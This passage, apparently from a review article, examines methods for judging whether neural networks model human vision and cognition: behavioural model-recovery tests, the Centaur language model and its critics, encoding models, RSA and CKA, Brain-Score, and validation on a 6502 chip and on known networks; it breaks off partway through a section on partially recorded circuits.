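Passing the metamer test is weak evidence that a network recognises things the way people do. A network that copied its input would pass perfectly, because only the original image would produce the same activity, yet it would recognise nothing. Failing the test shows that the network's features are not enough to explain how people recognise things, though the brain may still use those features.

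### Twenty models and 4.5 million judgements

Both kinds of designed stimulus test networks with little or no adjustment. Researchers often use a more lenient method, fitting a linear map from a network's activity to people's answers, much as an encoding model does for brain responses. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) tested whether this method identifies the right network when that network is among the candidates.

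They used a large set of odd-one-out judgements. On each trial, a person saw three photographs and chose the one least like the others. The final layer of a network gives a list of numbers xᵢ for photograph i, and a matrix W turns this into a new list zᵢ = xᵢW. The similarity of two photographs is the dot product Sᵢⱼ = zᵢ · zⱼ. For photographs a, b and c, the model's probability that a person chooses a is

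p(a) = exp(S_bc/T) / [exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T)].

So a is the likely choice when b and c resemble each other. The temperature T controls how variable the choices are.

For each of twenty vision networks with varied designs and training, Avitan and Golan found the W that best predicted 4.5 million human judgements. W is the same for every photograph, but it has many adjustable weights, a million for a layer of 1,000 units. After fitting, several networks predicted the judgements with accuracy close to the noise ceiling, and no single network was significantly better than the rest.

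The researchers then replaced the people with a network. They set T so that each fitted network's answers would be as variable as real ones, since people agree about the same three photographs only about two-thirds of the time. They chose one fitted network and drew synthetic answers from its probabilities. They then used the original activity of all twenty networks, including the one that had produced the answers, and fitted a new W for each to part of the synthetic data. Finally, they tested which network best predicted answers about photographs it had not been fitted on. If the method works, the network that produced the answers should predict them best.

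Avitan and Golan ran this contest 600 times for each amount of data, with each network serving as the source 30 times. Random guessing would pick the true source 5% of the time. With a few thousand trials, the true source won less than 20% of the contests. With 100,000 trials, which they consider typical of a small-scale experiment, it won less than half. Even with 4.2 million trials, it won less than 80%.

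Recovery did not improve when the researchers reduced every network to 500 features, giving each W the same number of weights, so having more units did not explain why the wrong networks won. When they added ten more candidates, recovery levelled off near 70%. Even then, the winning network had the same type of training (with labels, without labels or on images paired with text) as the network that had produced the answers just 73.7% of the time. One network, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, repeatedly won on answers that other networks had produced.

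Fitting a network to people's choices improves its predictions but also makes it harder to distinguish from other networks. Suppose that people and two networks each pick the odd one out from photographs of a red car, a red parrot and a grey cat. Network A's activity depends strongly on whether a thing is alive and weakly on its colour, and the reverse is true of network B. Before fitting, A picks the car and B picks the cat. If people pick the car, fitting will strengthen B's weak signal for living things, and B will then pick the car too. B now predicts people better, but fitting has removed the difference that distinguished it from A. The improvement holds for new photographs, so this is not overfitting in the usual sense.

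The simulations support this explanation. The more the fitting had changed a network's pattern of similarities, the harder it was to identify that network as the source of the data. Limiting W to fewer weights made the true source easier to recover but made the networks less accurate at predicting real people's behaviour. Avitan and Golan suggest several remedies, including choosing stimuli for which the models make different predictions. Their percentages apply to one task and one set of candidates, and don't show how severe the problem is for brain recordings.

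### Centaur and its critics

The most ambitious recent claim based on behaviour concerns a language model called Centaur. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) started with Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further on transcripts of 160 psychological experiments, which covered more than 60,000 people and 10 million choices. Each transcript gives the instructions and then, trial by trial, what one person saw and did. The researchers added new weights, equal to 0.15% of the original number, and trained these to predict only the person's responses.

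The researchers tested Centaur on data from people they had left out of its training. The score was the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for cognitive models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. This means Centaur typically gave the person's choice a probability of about 64%, and the cognitive models about 57%. Centaur predicted choices better than the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them. It also outperformed Llama on a familiar task with a new cover story, on a gambling game with an extra option, and on logic problems, a type of task left out of its training data.

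Binz and colleagues call Centaur a foundation model of human cognition and a step towards a unified theory, and say the next task is to turn it into such a theory. The Stanford cognitive scientist Russ Poldrack went further in the New York Times article *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*, describing it as the first model to do all these tasks "in a way that's just like a human subject".

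Several critics object to treating prediction as a theory of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether reproducing human behaviour shows that a model shares human cognitive mechanisms. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur proposes no mechanisms of cognition and is a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, since the same approach could fit almost any data with enough statistical regularity. In one test by Binz and colleagues, however, the trained model predicted human moves in economic games with 64% accuracy but those of an artificial agent with only 35%. It has evidently learned something specific to people, but this could be regularities in what they choose rather than the process by which they choose.

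*Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition and behaves implausibly under simple manipulations. Bowers and colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

Centaur's scores also depend on seeing what the person did on every earlier trial. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) use a game to explain why this matters. One option pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, until the odds swap after 50 trials. A rule that usually repeats the last choice will predict most of a person's moves, because people seldom switch. But if the same rule played the game itself, it would tend to stay with the old option after the swap.

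Namazova and colleagues therefore had Centaur play using only its own earlier choices. In the swapping game it adapted weakly, and in some runs not at all, whereas the original Llama adapted more convincingly despite predicting less well. In another game, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, but Centaur did not show this difference. It also did much worse than people on a card-sorting test from outside its training data.

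Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play the exploration game by itself and had reported human-like results. Binz's team compared total winnings and an estimate of how much each player explored, while Namazova's compared how often players chose the better option at each point in the game. A model can match people on winnings and estimated exploration and still miss how their choices change as the game goes on. The evidence from the swapping game is less direct, because Centaur had to predict choices made by a standard learning model, not by people.

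Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested which information Centaur uses. They took the four tasks on which it had predicted people best and either removed the instructions, replaced them with an order always to answer "J", or removed everything except the sequence of the person's choices. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks without instructions or with the order to answer "J", but with only the sequence of choices it beat them on two. It did best on every task with the original text.

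Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. Their first two changes are weak evidence for this. The remaining text still described each trial and its outcome, so a reader could work out much of the task from it. Centaur had also learned to predict people, and when a transcript shows someone ignoring an order to answer "J", the best prediction is that they will keep ignoring it. The result with choices alone is stronger evidence, because it suggests that part of Centaur's advantage comes from habits such as repeating or alternating answers. People do have these habits, but the habits reveal little about how people solve the task.

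The Centaur team did not respond to Live Science's questions about this study before it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who was not involved in either study, told Live Science that the wider programme was "not refuted" but that the critics had shifted the burden of proof. The nearest thing to a reply is in *MIDAS*, a grant proposal by Marcel Binz. Binz concedes the main philosophical point there by describing a model, apparently Centaur, as a useful black box that is "not explanatory in itself".

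The original paper does show how such a black box can help researchers find an explanation. In one experiment, people chose between two products that four experts of differing reliability had rated. A language model generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted and this rule did not, and found that people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A weighted mixture of the two strategies fitted the data as well as Centaur did. People can read and test this mixture, so any claim about mechanism then rests on it rather than on Centaur.

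Behavioural evidence can refute a claim of shared mechanism far more easily than it can establish one. If a network and a person went through the same steps, they would respond alike to the same stimulus, so a reliable difference shows that the steps differ somewhere. Researchers still have to rule out other explanations for the difference, such as that the network was trained only on still photographs, or that its probabilities need rescaling before they can be compared with human ratings. Agreement is weaker evidence, because it also fits every other mechanism that would have produced the same responses. Avitan and Golan's contests were an easier case than studies of real people, because the true source of the responses was always one of the candidates, which it never is when the responses come from people.

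## Comparing model activity with recorded brain activity

When a monkey labels a photograph, the experimenter gets one label from its behaviour but a firing rate from every neuron the electrodes can reach. Recordings therefore constrain a model far more tightly than behaviour does. But to compare thousands of network units with a few hundred neurons, researchers must fit a mapping between the two or reduce both to a summary. Avitan and Golan's contests showed that a fitted mapping can make the wrong network look right. The methods used to compare networks with brain data carry a similar risk, because each ignores certain differences.

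### Predicting neurons from network units

To build an encoding model, researchers show the same images to an animal and a network. They average each neuron's response to each image over repeated showings, choose a layer of the network and read out the activity of its units. Let y be the list of one neuron's responses, and let X be a table with a row for each image and a column for each unit. Ridge regression, the usual fitting method, finds the list of weights w that minimises

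‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖².

The first term is the total squared error of the predictions. The second penalises large weights, and the number λ sets how severe the penalty is. Without it, a layer with more units than there are images could usually fit the responses perfectly, noise included. The best weights are

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where I is the identity matrix.

Researchers test the weights on images that weren't used to fit them, because a good fit to the original images proves little. In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) did this with a widely used set of recordings of responses to 3,200 images at 168 sites in macaque IT. They split the images into five parts, fitted the weights on four, and predicted the responses to the fifth, repeating this until every part had served as the test.

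Even a perfect model would not score 100%, because a neuron responds a little differently each time it meets the same image. To allow for this, Kostousov and colleagues averaged over 50 showings and measured each site's split-half reliability ρ, the correlation between its average responses in two halves of the showings. They then divided the raw correlation between predicted and recorded responses by the noise ceiling:

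corrected r = r / √(ρ_predicted · ρ_recorded).

Suppose the predictions are perfectly repeatable, the neuron's reliability is 0.81 and the raw correlation is 0.63. The ceiling is √0.81 = 0.9, so the corrected correlation is 0.63/0.9 = 0.7. Squaring the raw and corrected correlations shows that the model explains 40% of the total variance and 49% of the variance that any model could explain.

An encoding model's predictions do not depend on how a network distributes information over its units. Rotating the network's activity, so that every unit becomes a mixture of the old ones, would leave the predictions of ridge regression exactly the same. Surplus features also have little effect, since units that match nothing in the brain can receive weights near zero. Some network units, like some regions of the human brain, respond most strongly to faces, bodies or places, but *Category selectivity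 observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity observed in artificial neural networks* reports that these units are neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the responses of those regions.

Researchers also have some freedom in choosing which layer to compare with a brain area. The standard procedure assumes that one layer corresponds to one area. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* calls this a strong assumption, since modern networks have many more layers than the ventral stream has areas.

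Two networks can also get the same score for different reasons. *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (Canatar and Feather, 2023) splits the prediction error into the effects of how a network's activity spreads over different directions, how well those directions align with the neural responses, and how many images were used for fitting. The many networks that predicted visual cortex well had several different combinations of spread and alignment.

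### Comparing which stimuli look alike

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids fitting by never matching units to neurons. For each pair of stimuli i and j, the researcher calculates how differently one system responds to them, usually as

dᵢⱼ = 1 − corr(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where xᵢ is the list of all the units' (or neurons') responses to stimulus i. The dissimilarity is 0 for identical patterns and 2 for exactly opposite ones. The RSA score is the correlation between the dissimilarities in the brain and those in the network.

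In a hypothetical example, four photographs show a dog and a horse on grass, and a cup and a kettle in a kitchen. Three neurons respond only to the objects. Their responses are (2, 1, 0) to the dog, (2, 0, 1) to the horse, (0, 1, 2) to the cup and (0, 2, 1) to the kettle. The network has three units that respond only to the background, with responses of (5, 3, 1) to grass and (1, 3, 5) to a kitchen. The last column of the table gives the network's dissimilarities after the horse and the cup swap backgrounds.

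| Pair | Neurons | Network | Network after the trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, horse | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| dog, cup | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| dog, kettle | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| horse, cup | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| horse, kettle | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| cup, kettle | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

With the original photographs, the first two columns correlate at 0.94, which is an excellent RSA score even though the network cannot detect objects. After the trade, the score falls to −0.76.

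RSA does not depend on which unit does what or, with this measure of dissimilarity, on how strongly a system responds overall. Doubling every neuron's response to the dog, for example, would not change the table. Unlike an encoding model, RSA penalizes a network for extra features, because they alter its dissimilarities.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019 for comparing networks with one another, is a close relative. Let X hold the network's activity and Y the brain's, with a row for each stimulus, and subtract from each column its average. The linear version is then

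CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every neuron and every unit, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. CKA ignores rotations and changes of overall scale. Because it squares covariances, the features that vary most dominate it, so two systems can score close to 1 and still differ in some faint signal that one of them uses to make its decision. In the example, CKA is 0.95 for the original photographs and exactly 0 after the trade.

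Using an encoding model would lead to the same mistake. The first neuron responds with 2 to both animals and 0 to both utensils, so a linear map from the network's background signal predicts its responses perfectly. Testing the map on held-out images won't reveal the mistake if they share the confound. For example, the map would also correctly predict the neuron's response to a new photograph of a sheep in a field.

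The problem also occurs outside toy examples. In simulations by Marin Dujmović, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, systems that classify objects in qualitatively different ways still had high RSA scores because the images contained confounds of this sort. The researchers suspect that many existing image sets contain such confounds, and recommend deliberately changing the images to break the link, as trading the backgrounds does.

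Researchers can disagree about whether a given feature is a confound. Gaurav Malhotra and Bowers argued in 2024 that background processing accounts for a disproportionate share of how well networks predict IT. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, reply that IT carries information about more than an object's category, so a good model of IT should respond to backgrounds too. This answers the objection if the network and the monkey extract the same information about the background, but in the example the neurons did not respond to the background.

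### The rise of the brain score

The case for these methods began in 2014, when Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported that networks that were better at recognising objects also tended to be better at predicting the activity of neurons in IT. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) add in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that a network trained only to classify objects matched the neurons more closely than one trained directly to predict them. These results suggested that evolution and engineering had found similar solutions because they faced the same problem, and that neuroscientists could get better models of the brain by waiting for better AI.

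In 2018 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues turned the comparison into a public contest called Brain-Score. Anyone can submit a network, and the site ranks it by how well it predicts data from dozens of neural and behavioural experiments. The data are private, which makes it harder to tailor a network to them.

Supporters of this approach can point out that trained networks predict large-scale neural activity better than the theories they replaced. Feather and colleagues list several of these older theories, which researchers built by hand from features they could interpret. Gabor filters, which detect stripes of a particular width and angle, were the standard account of V1. HMAX, a designed hierarchy of feature detectors, and various descriptions of shape played the same role for V4 and IT. The networks' better predictions are an achievement, particularly since the networks often learned from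 photographs unlike the test images.

Critics suspect that linear regression is so flexible that almost any large network would score well. Feather and colleagues argue that if this were true, scores would have risen steadily as researchers adjusted their models, but scores have levelled off or fallen. The biggest gains came from advances in AI, such as deeper networks and training without labels. Feather and colleagues also say that the same kinds of training and architecture generally score best under regression and under measures that involve no fitting, such as RSA. Other researchers have found much weaker agreement between the two in how they rank individual models.

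The early finding that more accurate networks better predict neural activity in IT no longer holds for the most accurate networks. Linsley and colleagues report that, on the Brain-Score data for IT, networks improved as models of the neurons until they reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard set of photographs in a thousand categories. Networks at that level explained about half of the neural variance, and more accurate networks explained less. Linsley and colleagues found the same reversal when they tested hundreds of networks from a public library on recordings from monkeys that looked at different parts of natural scenes. Of these networks, 111 matched human accuracy and four exceeded it, but EVA-02, a 2023 network with superhuman accuracy, fitted IT no better than a small network from 2019.

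The reversal weakens the argument from a shared problem. Networks that recognize objects better no longer resemble the brain more, so there is evidently more than one way to do the task well. Linsley and colleagues think the newer networks use features that people don't. In support, they report that training networks to rely on the parts of an image that people find informative improves the match with IT.

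The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (November 2026) described neuroscientists as divided over whether large models that predict brain responses will help explain how brains work.

### Many networks tied at the top

If the best-scoring network is the best hypothesis about the brain, it matters whether there is a single best network. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) compared 47 networks with fMRI recordings from ten people who had watched more than a thousand three-second video clips. They chose a layer and fitted the ridge regressions using 1,000 clips that each person had seen three times. They then tested the networks on 102 other clips that each person had seen ten times, and calculated ridge and RSA scores for 19 visual regions.

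The V-JEPA 2 networks, which learn from video without labels, had the highest scores overall. They scored only slightly higher than two versions of CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, and VGGT, which learns to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes. These networks differ in architecture, training data and purpose.

Höfling and colleagues repeatedly resampled their ten participants at random, with replacement, to compute a 95% confidence interval for the top network's average score. They counted any network whose average fell inside this interval as effectively tied with the top one, and most regions had several such networks. A larger study might separate some of these networks, since the intervals are fairly wide with only ten people, but the result undermines any claim that rests on one network's narrow lead.

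The researchers then looked for a property that would distinguish the tied networks. They reasoned that a good model of V1 should relate to the rest of the visual system as V1 does, and in particular should predict V1 better than it predicts higher areas. They scored one person's V1 activity against each of 19 regions in another person's visual system, including V1 itself, and called the list of scores V1's "alignment pattern". They did the same for every other region and for each network layer. The correlation between a layer's pattern and a region's pattern measures how well the layer reproduces that region's relations to the rest of the visual system.

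The lists were very consistent from person to person and differed between regions. For six of the 19 regions, the lists also resembled the anatomical connections measured in a separate group of 1,065 people more than chance would predict. No network matched a region's list as well as other brains did. The network with the best ordinary score often did not have the best-matching list, and the V-JEPA networks did badly for most regions despite leading the original ranking. Requiring a network to be at or near the top on both measures ruled out most candidates.

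This is good evidence that a high score for a region does not mean a network does what that region does. It is weaker evidence about how far the networks are from the brain, because two people's scans share features that no network has. These include the blurring of fMRI signals between neighbouring regions and the effects of attention or alertness, and they could explain some of the networks' shortfall.

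### Predicting the network from the brain

Researchers use an encoding model to test whether the brain's features are somewhere in the network. In *Reverse Predictivity* (2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026), Muzellec and Kar also tested whether the network's features are in the brain. They did the same calculation with the roles exchanged, predicting each network unit's activity from a weighted sum of the recorded neurons' activity.

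According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the monkeys saw 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, including bears, chairs and planes, against natural backgrounds. They also saw 300 images in other styles, such as outlines and drawings. *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), a conference paper on the same project, reports recordings from 288 sites in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of two macaques.

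The networks' activity explained about 50% of the variance in the neurons' responses. Neural activity was much worse at predicting the networks' activity, and many network units could not be predicted from it. But when Muzellec and Kar predicted one monkey's neurons from the other's, the predictions were about equally accurate in both directions.

The size of the gap varies between networks. Kostousov and colleagues found that the recordings from 168 sites explained only 12% of the variance in the units of a standard ResNet-50 trained without labels. They think the gap is related to how a network spreads its activity over different dimensions, so they retrained the network with an added penalty that concentrated its activity in fewer dimensions. The recordings then explained up to 29% of the variance.

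The improvement came with a drop in F, the share of variance in the neurons that the network explains. Kostousov and colleagues combine F with R, the share of variance in the network that the neurons explain, in a single score, 2FR/(F + R). This score rose from about 20% to 31%. With R at 29%, that implies an F of only about 33%, well below its value before the change.

A few hundred recording sites are a minute sample of IT, so a network unit may look unpredictable only because its counterpart in the brain wasn't recorded. Unpredictable units therefore don't establish that networks contain a great deal that brains don't. Thobani and colleagues, who also favour mapping in both directions, list this sampling problem as unresolved. The comparison between monkeys addresses it only in part, because both sides of that comparison are small samples of neurons, whereas all of a network's units are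 available. The retraining experiment doesn't settle the matter either, because activity that varies along fewer dimensions is easier to predict from a small sample, whether or not it has become more like the brain's.

Behavioural data provide some independent evidence that the distinction matters. The monkeys in the conference paper performed 45 tasks, one for each possible pair of the ten objects, and 80 people provided human data. Muzellec and Kar ranked network units by how much of their variance the neurons explained. The top tenth were better than the bottom tenth at predicting which images people and monkeys found difficult. If some units were unpredictable only because of poor sampling, there would be no obvious reason for them to predict difficulty less well.

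### Using other brains as the standard

A noise ceiling based on one animal's repeated responses sets a standard for models that no other animal would meet, because brains differ. Feather, Khosla and colleagues therefore propose the "NeuroAI Turing Test", which a model passes if it resembles each brain as closely as the brains resemble one another. The name refers to Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell its conversation from a person's. The new test compares internal activity as well as behaviour.

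The researcher chooses a measure of distance M, such as one based on ridge regression or RSA. After correcting for noise, the researcher lists the distances M(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) between every two animals and, separately, the distances M(Xₘ, Xᵢ) between the model and each animal. The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two lists and the model's distances are not systematically larger.

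By this standard, networks are closer to the brain than the usual scores suggest. Feather and colleagues report that the best ones reach about 90% of the similarity between animals on the classic recordings from macaque IT, and nearly 90% in the visual cortex of mice, but fall far short in an area of the macaque's frontal cortex. Feather and colleagues conclude that the classic IT recordings are now of little use for distinguishing good models from better ones, and that the field needs harder tests.

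The rule for passing has a weakness. Failing to find a difference counts in the model's favour, so the test is easier to pass with less data. In an experiment with two monkeys, each list contains at most two numbers, and a rank test of two numbers against two cannot reach the usual 5% threshold, however poor the model is. Whether the model passes then depends only on the second condition. Feather and colleagues accept that small or noisy datasets make the test too lenient, and advise researchers to check whether the similarity between animals is still growing as they add neurons, images or repetitions.

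Noise can also let a network beat the standard without being especially brain-like. Höfling and colleagues found that, with ridge regression, the best networks predicted fMRI responses at least as well as another person's brain did in almost every region. This result did not hold with RSA. Networks have an advantage because their activity has no scanner noise, while one person's scan is a noisy predictor of another's. When Höfling and colleagues averaged nine people's scans to predict the tenth, the standard rose substantially.

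The test does not specify M, and a lenient M makes it easy to pass. Thobani and colleagues propose using their "inter-animal transform class", the strictest set of mappings that still predicts one animal's brain activity from another's as well as possible. A set is stricter than another if it is a proper subset of the other. For instance, one-to-one matching of neurons is stricter than linear mapping because every one-to-one match is also a linear map.

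Thobani and colleagues began with artificial networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. A linear map between two of these networks did only moderately well at the middle layers. The cause was the activation function, the nonlinear function that converts a unit's summed input into its output. The summed inputs were close to linearly related in any two networks, but the activation function then distorted each network's activity differently. They therefore undid the activation function, applied a linear map and reapplied the function. This "zippering" predicted one network's activity from another's considerably better than a linear map alone and about as well as a far more flexible seven-layer network.

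A good mapping should also keep different areas apart. For each area in each subject, let a be its average dissimilarity to the same area in other subjects, and b its average dissimilarity to all the other areas. The researchers score the mapping by

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

which approaches 1 when areas are easy to tell apart. If a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, then s = 0.75. One might expect the strictest mapping to score highest, but a version of one-to-one matching did worse than a linear map, because it failed to recognise the same area in two individuals. This held for the simulated networks, for recordings from 31 mice and for fMRI scans of people. Zippering had the edge in mice, while in people the linear map did best, perhaps because fMRI is too coarse to reveal the effect of the curve.

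Thobani and colleagues infer that predicting accurately doesn't conflict with identifying mechanisms. This seems at odds with Avitan and Golan, who found that restricting the fitted weights made the true network easier to pick out but its predictions of people less accurate. However, Thobani and colleagues tested whether V1 could be distinguished from a higher area, and success at that doesn't guarantee success at distinguishing the right network from a similar one, which is what Avitan and Golan tested.

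Two-way mapping has helped tell rival networks apart in at least one case. Some networks have their units laid out on a sheet and are trained to make neighbouring units respond alike, as neighbouring neurons do in the cortex. Linear maps from network to brain barely distinguished these networks from ordinary ones, but maps from brain to network clearly showed that the sheet-like networks matched the brain better.

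If a network met both standards, its recorded activity on the tested images would differ from an animal's only in the ways that individual animals differ from each other. That would mean more than a high rank on a leaderboard, because it would count against any rival theory that predicts a noticeably different pattern of activity.

But passing would not show that the network turns images into that activity by the same steps as the brain. A computer file of a third monkey's recorded responses would pass the neural part of the test because the responses come from a real brain, even though the file computes nothing. Cao and Yamins require a model to run on new inputs, which excludes the file but not a working network that produces the same activity through different steps.

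The result would also apply only to the conditions of the experiment. The classic macaque data, on which networks do well, cover about the first 200 milliseconds after an image appears. Neurons in IT can change what they signal within that time. Caltech's *Fixed or flexible* describes a 2026 experiment in which these neurons switched, in roughly 20 milliseconds, from a code suited to detecting a face to one suited to identifying it. A network whose units have fixed functions does not switch like this, but averaging each neuron's spikes over a longer window would hide the difference. The animal's task also matters. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* reports that networks predicted IT better when monkeys looked at images passively than when they performed a task, and that the drop was larger for later responses.

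Passing also would not show how the system came to work as it does. Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues compared human brain activity with the error signals that adjust a network's weights during training. The timing and location of the matches did not fit what they would expect if the brain learned similarly. They conclude that networks and brains may end up with similar representations but probably learn them by fundamentally different mechanisms.

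## Testing the methods on systems whose workings are known

A high brain score is hard to interpret because nobody knows in detail how the brain produces the recorded activity. Researchers can test the analysis by applying it to a system they already understand, such as a computer chip, an artificial network or a simulated animal. They record from the system as they would from a brain, run the analysis and compare the result with how the system actually works. Avitan and Golan did this for behavioural data, using a network in place of people. Such tests avoid a circular problem that the computer scientist Eric Jonas describes in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*: neuroscientists need data to test their algorithms, but they can't tell whether the data will be useful until the algorithms have been tested.

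A failure in such a test usually counts for more than a success. The known system tends to be simpler than a brain, the recordings have little or no noise, and the right answer is often among the candidates. There is little reason to trust a method on a brain if it fails under these easier conditions, but a method that succeeds under them may still fail on a brain.

### A chip that runs three video games

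Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer and, in nearly identical form, the Atari games console. Another team had already photographed the chip's silicon through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. The simulation built from this work is accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and Jonas and Kording treated these three games as the chip's behaviours.

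Engineers already have a good explanation of how this chip works. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the circuits that carry it out, such as an adder that sums the numbers in two small stores called registers. The adder is made of logic gates, each of which is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard neuroscience methods would produce a similar description.

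They imitated brain lesions by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, then checking whether the game still drew its first frame. Damage to any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. No transistor in the chip is specialised for a game, although a neuroscientist who found neurons like those 186 might be tempted to call them Donkey Kong cells or Space Invaders cells. Each transistor belongs to a general circuit, such as an adder, and the games presumably differ in which of these circuits they use before the first frame appears. The lesions correctly showed which transistors each game needed, but not what those transistors do.

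Jonas and Kording also treated each transistor's switch from off to on as a spike. Some transistors' switching rates varied strongly with the brightness of the pixel the chip had just drawn, much as neurons in visual areas respond to particular features of an image. None of the five transistors they show has a direct role in setting the brightness. The correlation probably arose because the picture and the chip's activity both changed from one stage of the game to the next.

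Other methods gave both true and false results. Averaging the switching over small regions of the chip produced rhythms that resembled brain waves but were only by-products of the computation. Granger causality, which tests whether the past of one signal improves predictions of another, correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of sums. But in Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction, and in Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently. A method that compressed the activity of all the transistors into six signals found the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both are real variables, but finding them did little to explain how the chip processes an instruction.

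Jonas and Kording accept that a chip differs from a brain in many ways. Neurons are analogue, work far more slowly than transistors and typically have several orders of magnitude more inputs. Brains also evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip in a few years. But several of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. It has only one type of transistor and no randomness, and the experimenter can reach every part of it.

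This reply is stronger for some methods than for others. A shared cause can produce a misleading correlation in any system, so the lesson about pixel brightness applies to brains too. Lesions may be more informative in brains than in the chip, because brain areas are more specialised, while a general-purpose processor uses the same adder for every game. Jonas and Kording themselves say that a large mammalian brain is far more specialised than the chip.

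The games also made the test harder than it had to be, since each one uses many functions at once. Jonas and Kording say the lesions would have been more informative if they had controlled which code the chip was running, for example by having it repeat one arithmetic operation. They also had no numerical measure of understanding, so they judged that the methods had failed by comparing the results with what engineering students learn, whereas later studies used tests that could be scored.

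### Known networks in the brain's place

By 2023, networks with very different designs had nearly tied at predicting activity in the visual areas V2, V4 and IT. Either they were about equally good models of these areas, or the scoring method could not distinguish between them. Han, Poggio and Cheung investigated this in *System Identification of Neural Systems* (2023) by having models predict the activity of an artificial network instead of a monkey's brain.

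The researchers used six network designs, including a transformer, several convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, and CORnet-S, a recurrent network, which passes some signals through the same layers more than once. They treated each design in turn as the target, standing in for the brain, and recorded 3,000 units from each of its layers. They then compared how well all six designs, as candidates, predicted the recordings. For five targets, the correct candidate was the same design trained from different random starting weights, and for the sixth it was an exact duplicate.

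Linear regression gave the correct design the highest score for most layers, but a different design scored highest for several layers in three of the targets. For one of these targets, ResNet18, the recurrent network CORnet-S scored higher than the correct design, even though ResNet18 has no recurrent connections. This mistake matters because researchers had argued that the ventral stream is recurrent partly on the grounds that recurrent networks predicted its neurons better.

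CKA, which needs no fitted map, ranked the correct design first for every target. Its margin was sometimes small, but became clear when the researchers recorded every unit. Photographs and rendered objects separated the designs better than pictures of textures and noise, even at early layers. At the time, Brain-Score used textures and noise to test models of V1 and V2.

Neuroscientists often care less about the brain's exact design than about a general feature, such as whether it does anything like the attention operation in a transformer. To test whether the methods can detect such a feature, Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers. They used three of these networks in turn as the target, and left the target's own design out of the comparison. The two families did not differ significantly at 15 of the 54 target layers under CKA, or at 10 under regression.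 Scores also varied widely within each family, so a study with only a few networks of each kind could easily favour the wrong family.

Another comparison suggests that raising brain scores further may not help much. AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, predicted the monkey recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. The comparison is loose because the monkey data come from far fewer recording sites and contain noise. But it means that a network can have the right design and still score no higher than existing networks do on the brain.

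Han and colleagues tested a few networks that are now old, and their results show that mistakes happen but don't give a reliable rate. Avitan and Golan later used twenty networks and simulated behaviour to measure how often mistakes happen on one task. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) tested a remedy, choosing stimuli that make the candidate networks disagree. Known networks generated simulated similarity data, and a separate copy of each was compared with the alternatives on how well it matched the data. The chosen stimuli identified the true network more often than random stimuli did, in all three families of stimuli tested.

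### Recording only part of a circuit

In the networks that Han and colleagues studied, activity depends only on the current image. Activity in many brain circuits also depends on past inputs. Researchers often study these circuits by training a recurrent network to reproduce the recorded activity, then analysing the network in place of the brain. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this method works when the recordings cover only part of the circuit.

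They simulated two circuits that add up an input over time. Both follow the equation

τ dz/dt = −z + Jz + bu,

where z lists the activity of all the neurons, u is the input and b determines how it enters the circuit. The matrix J holds the strengths of the connections, and τ is the time an unconnected neuron's activity takes to fade.

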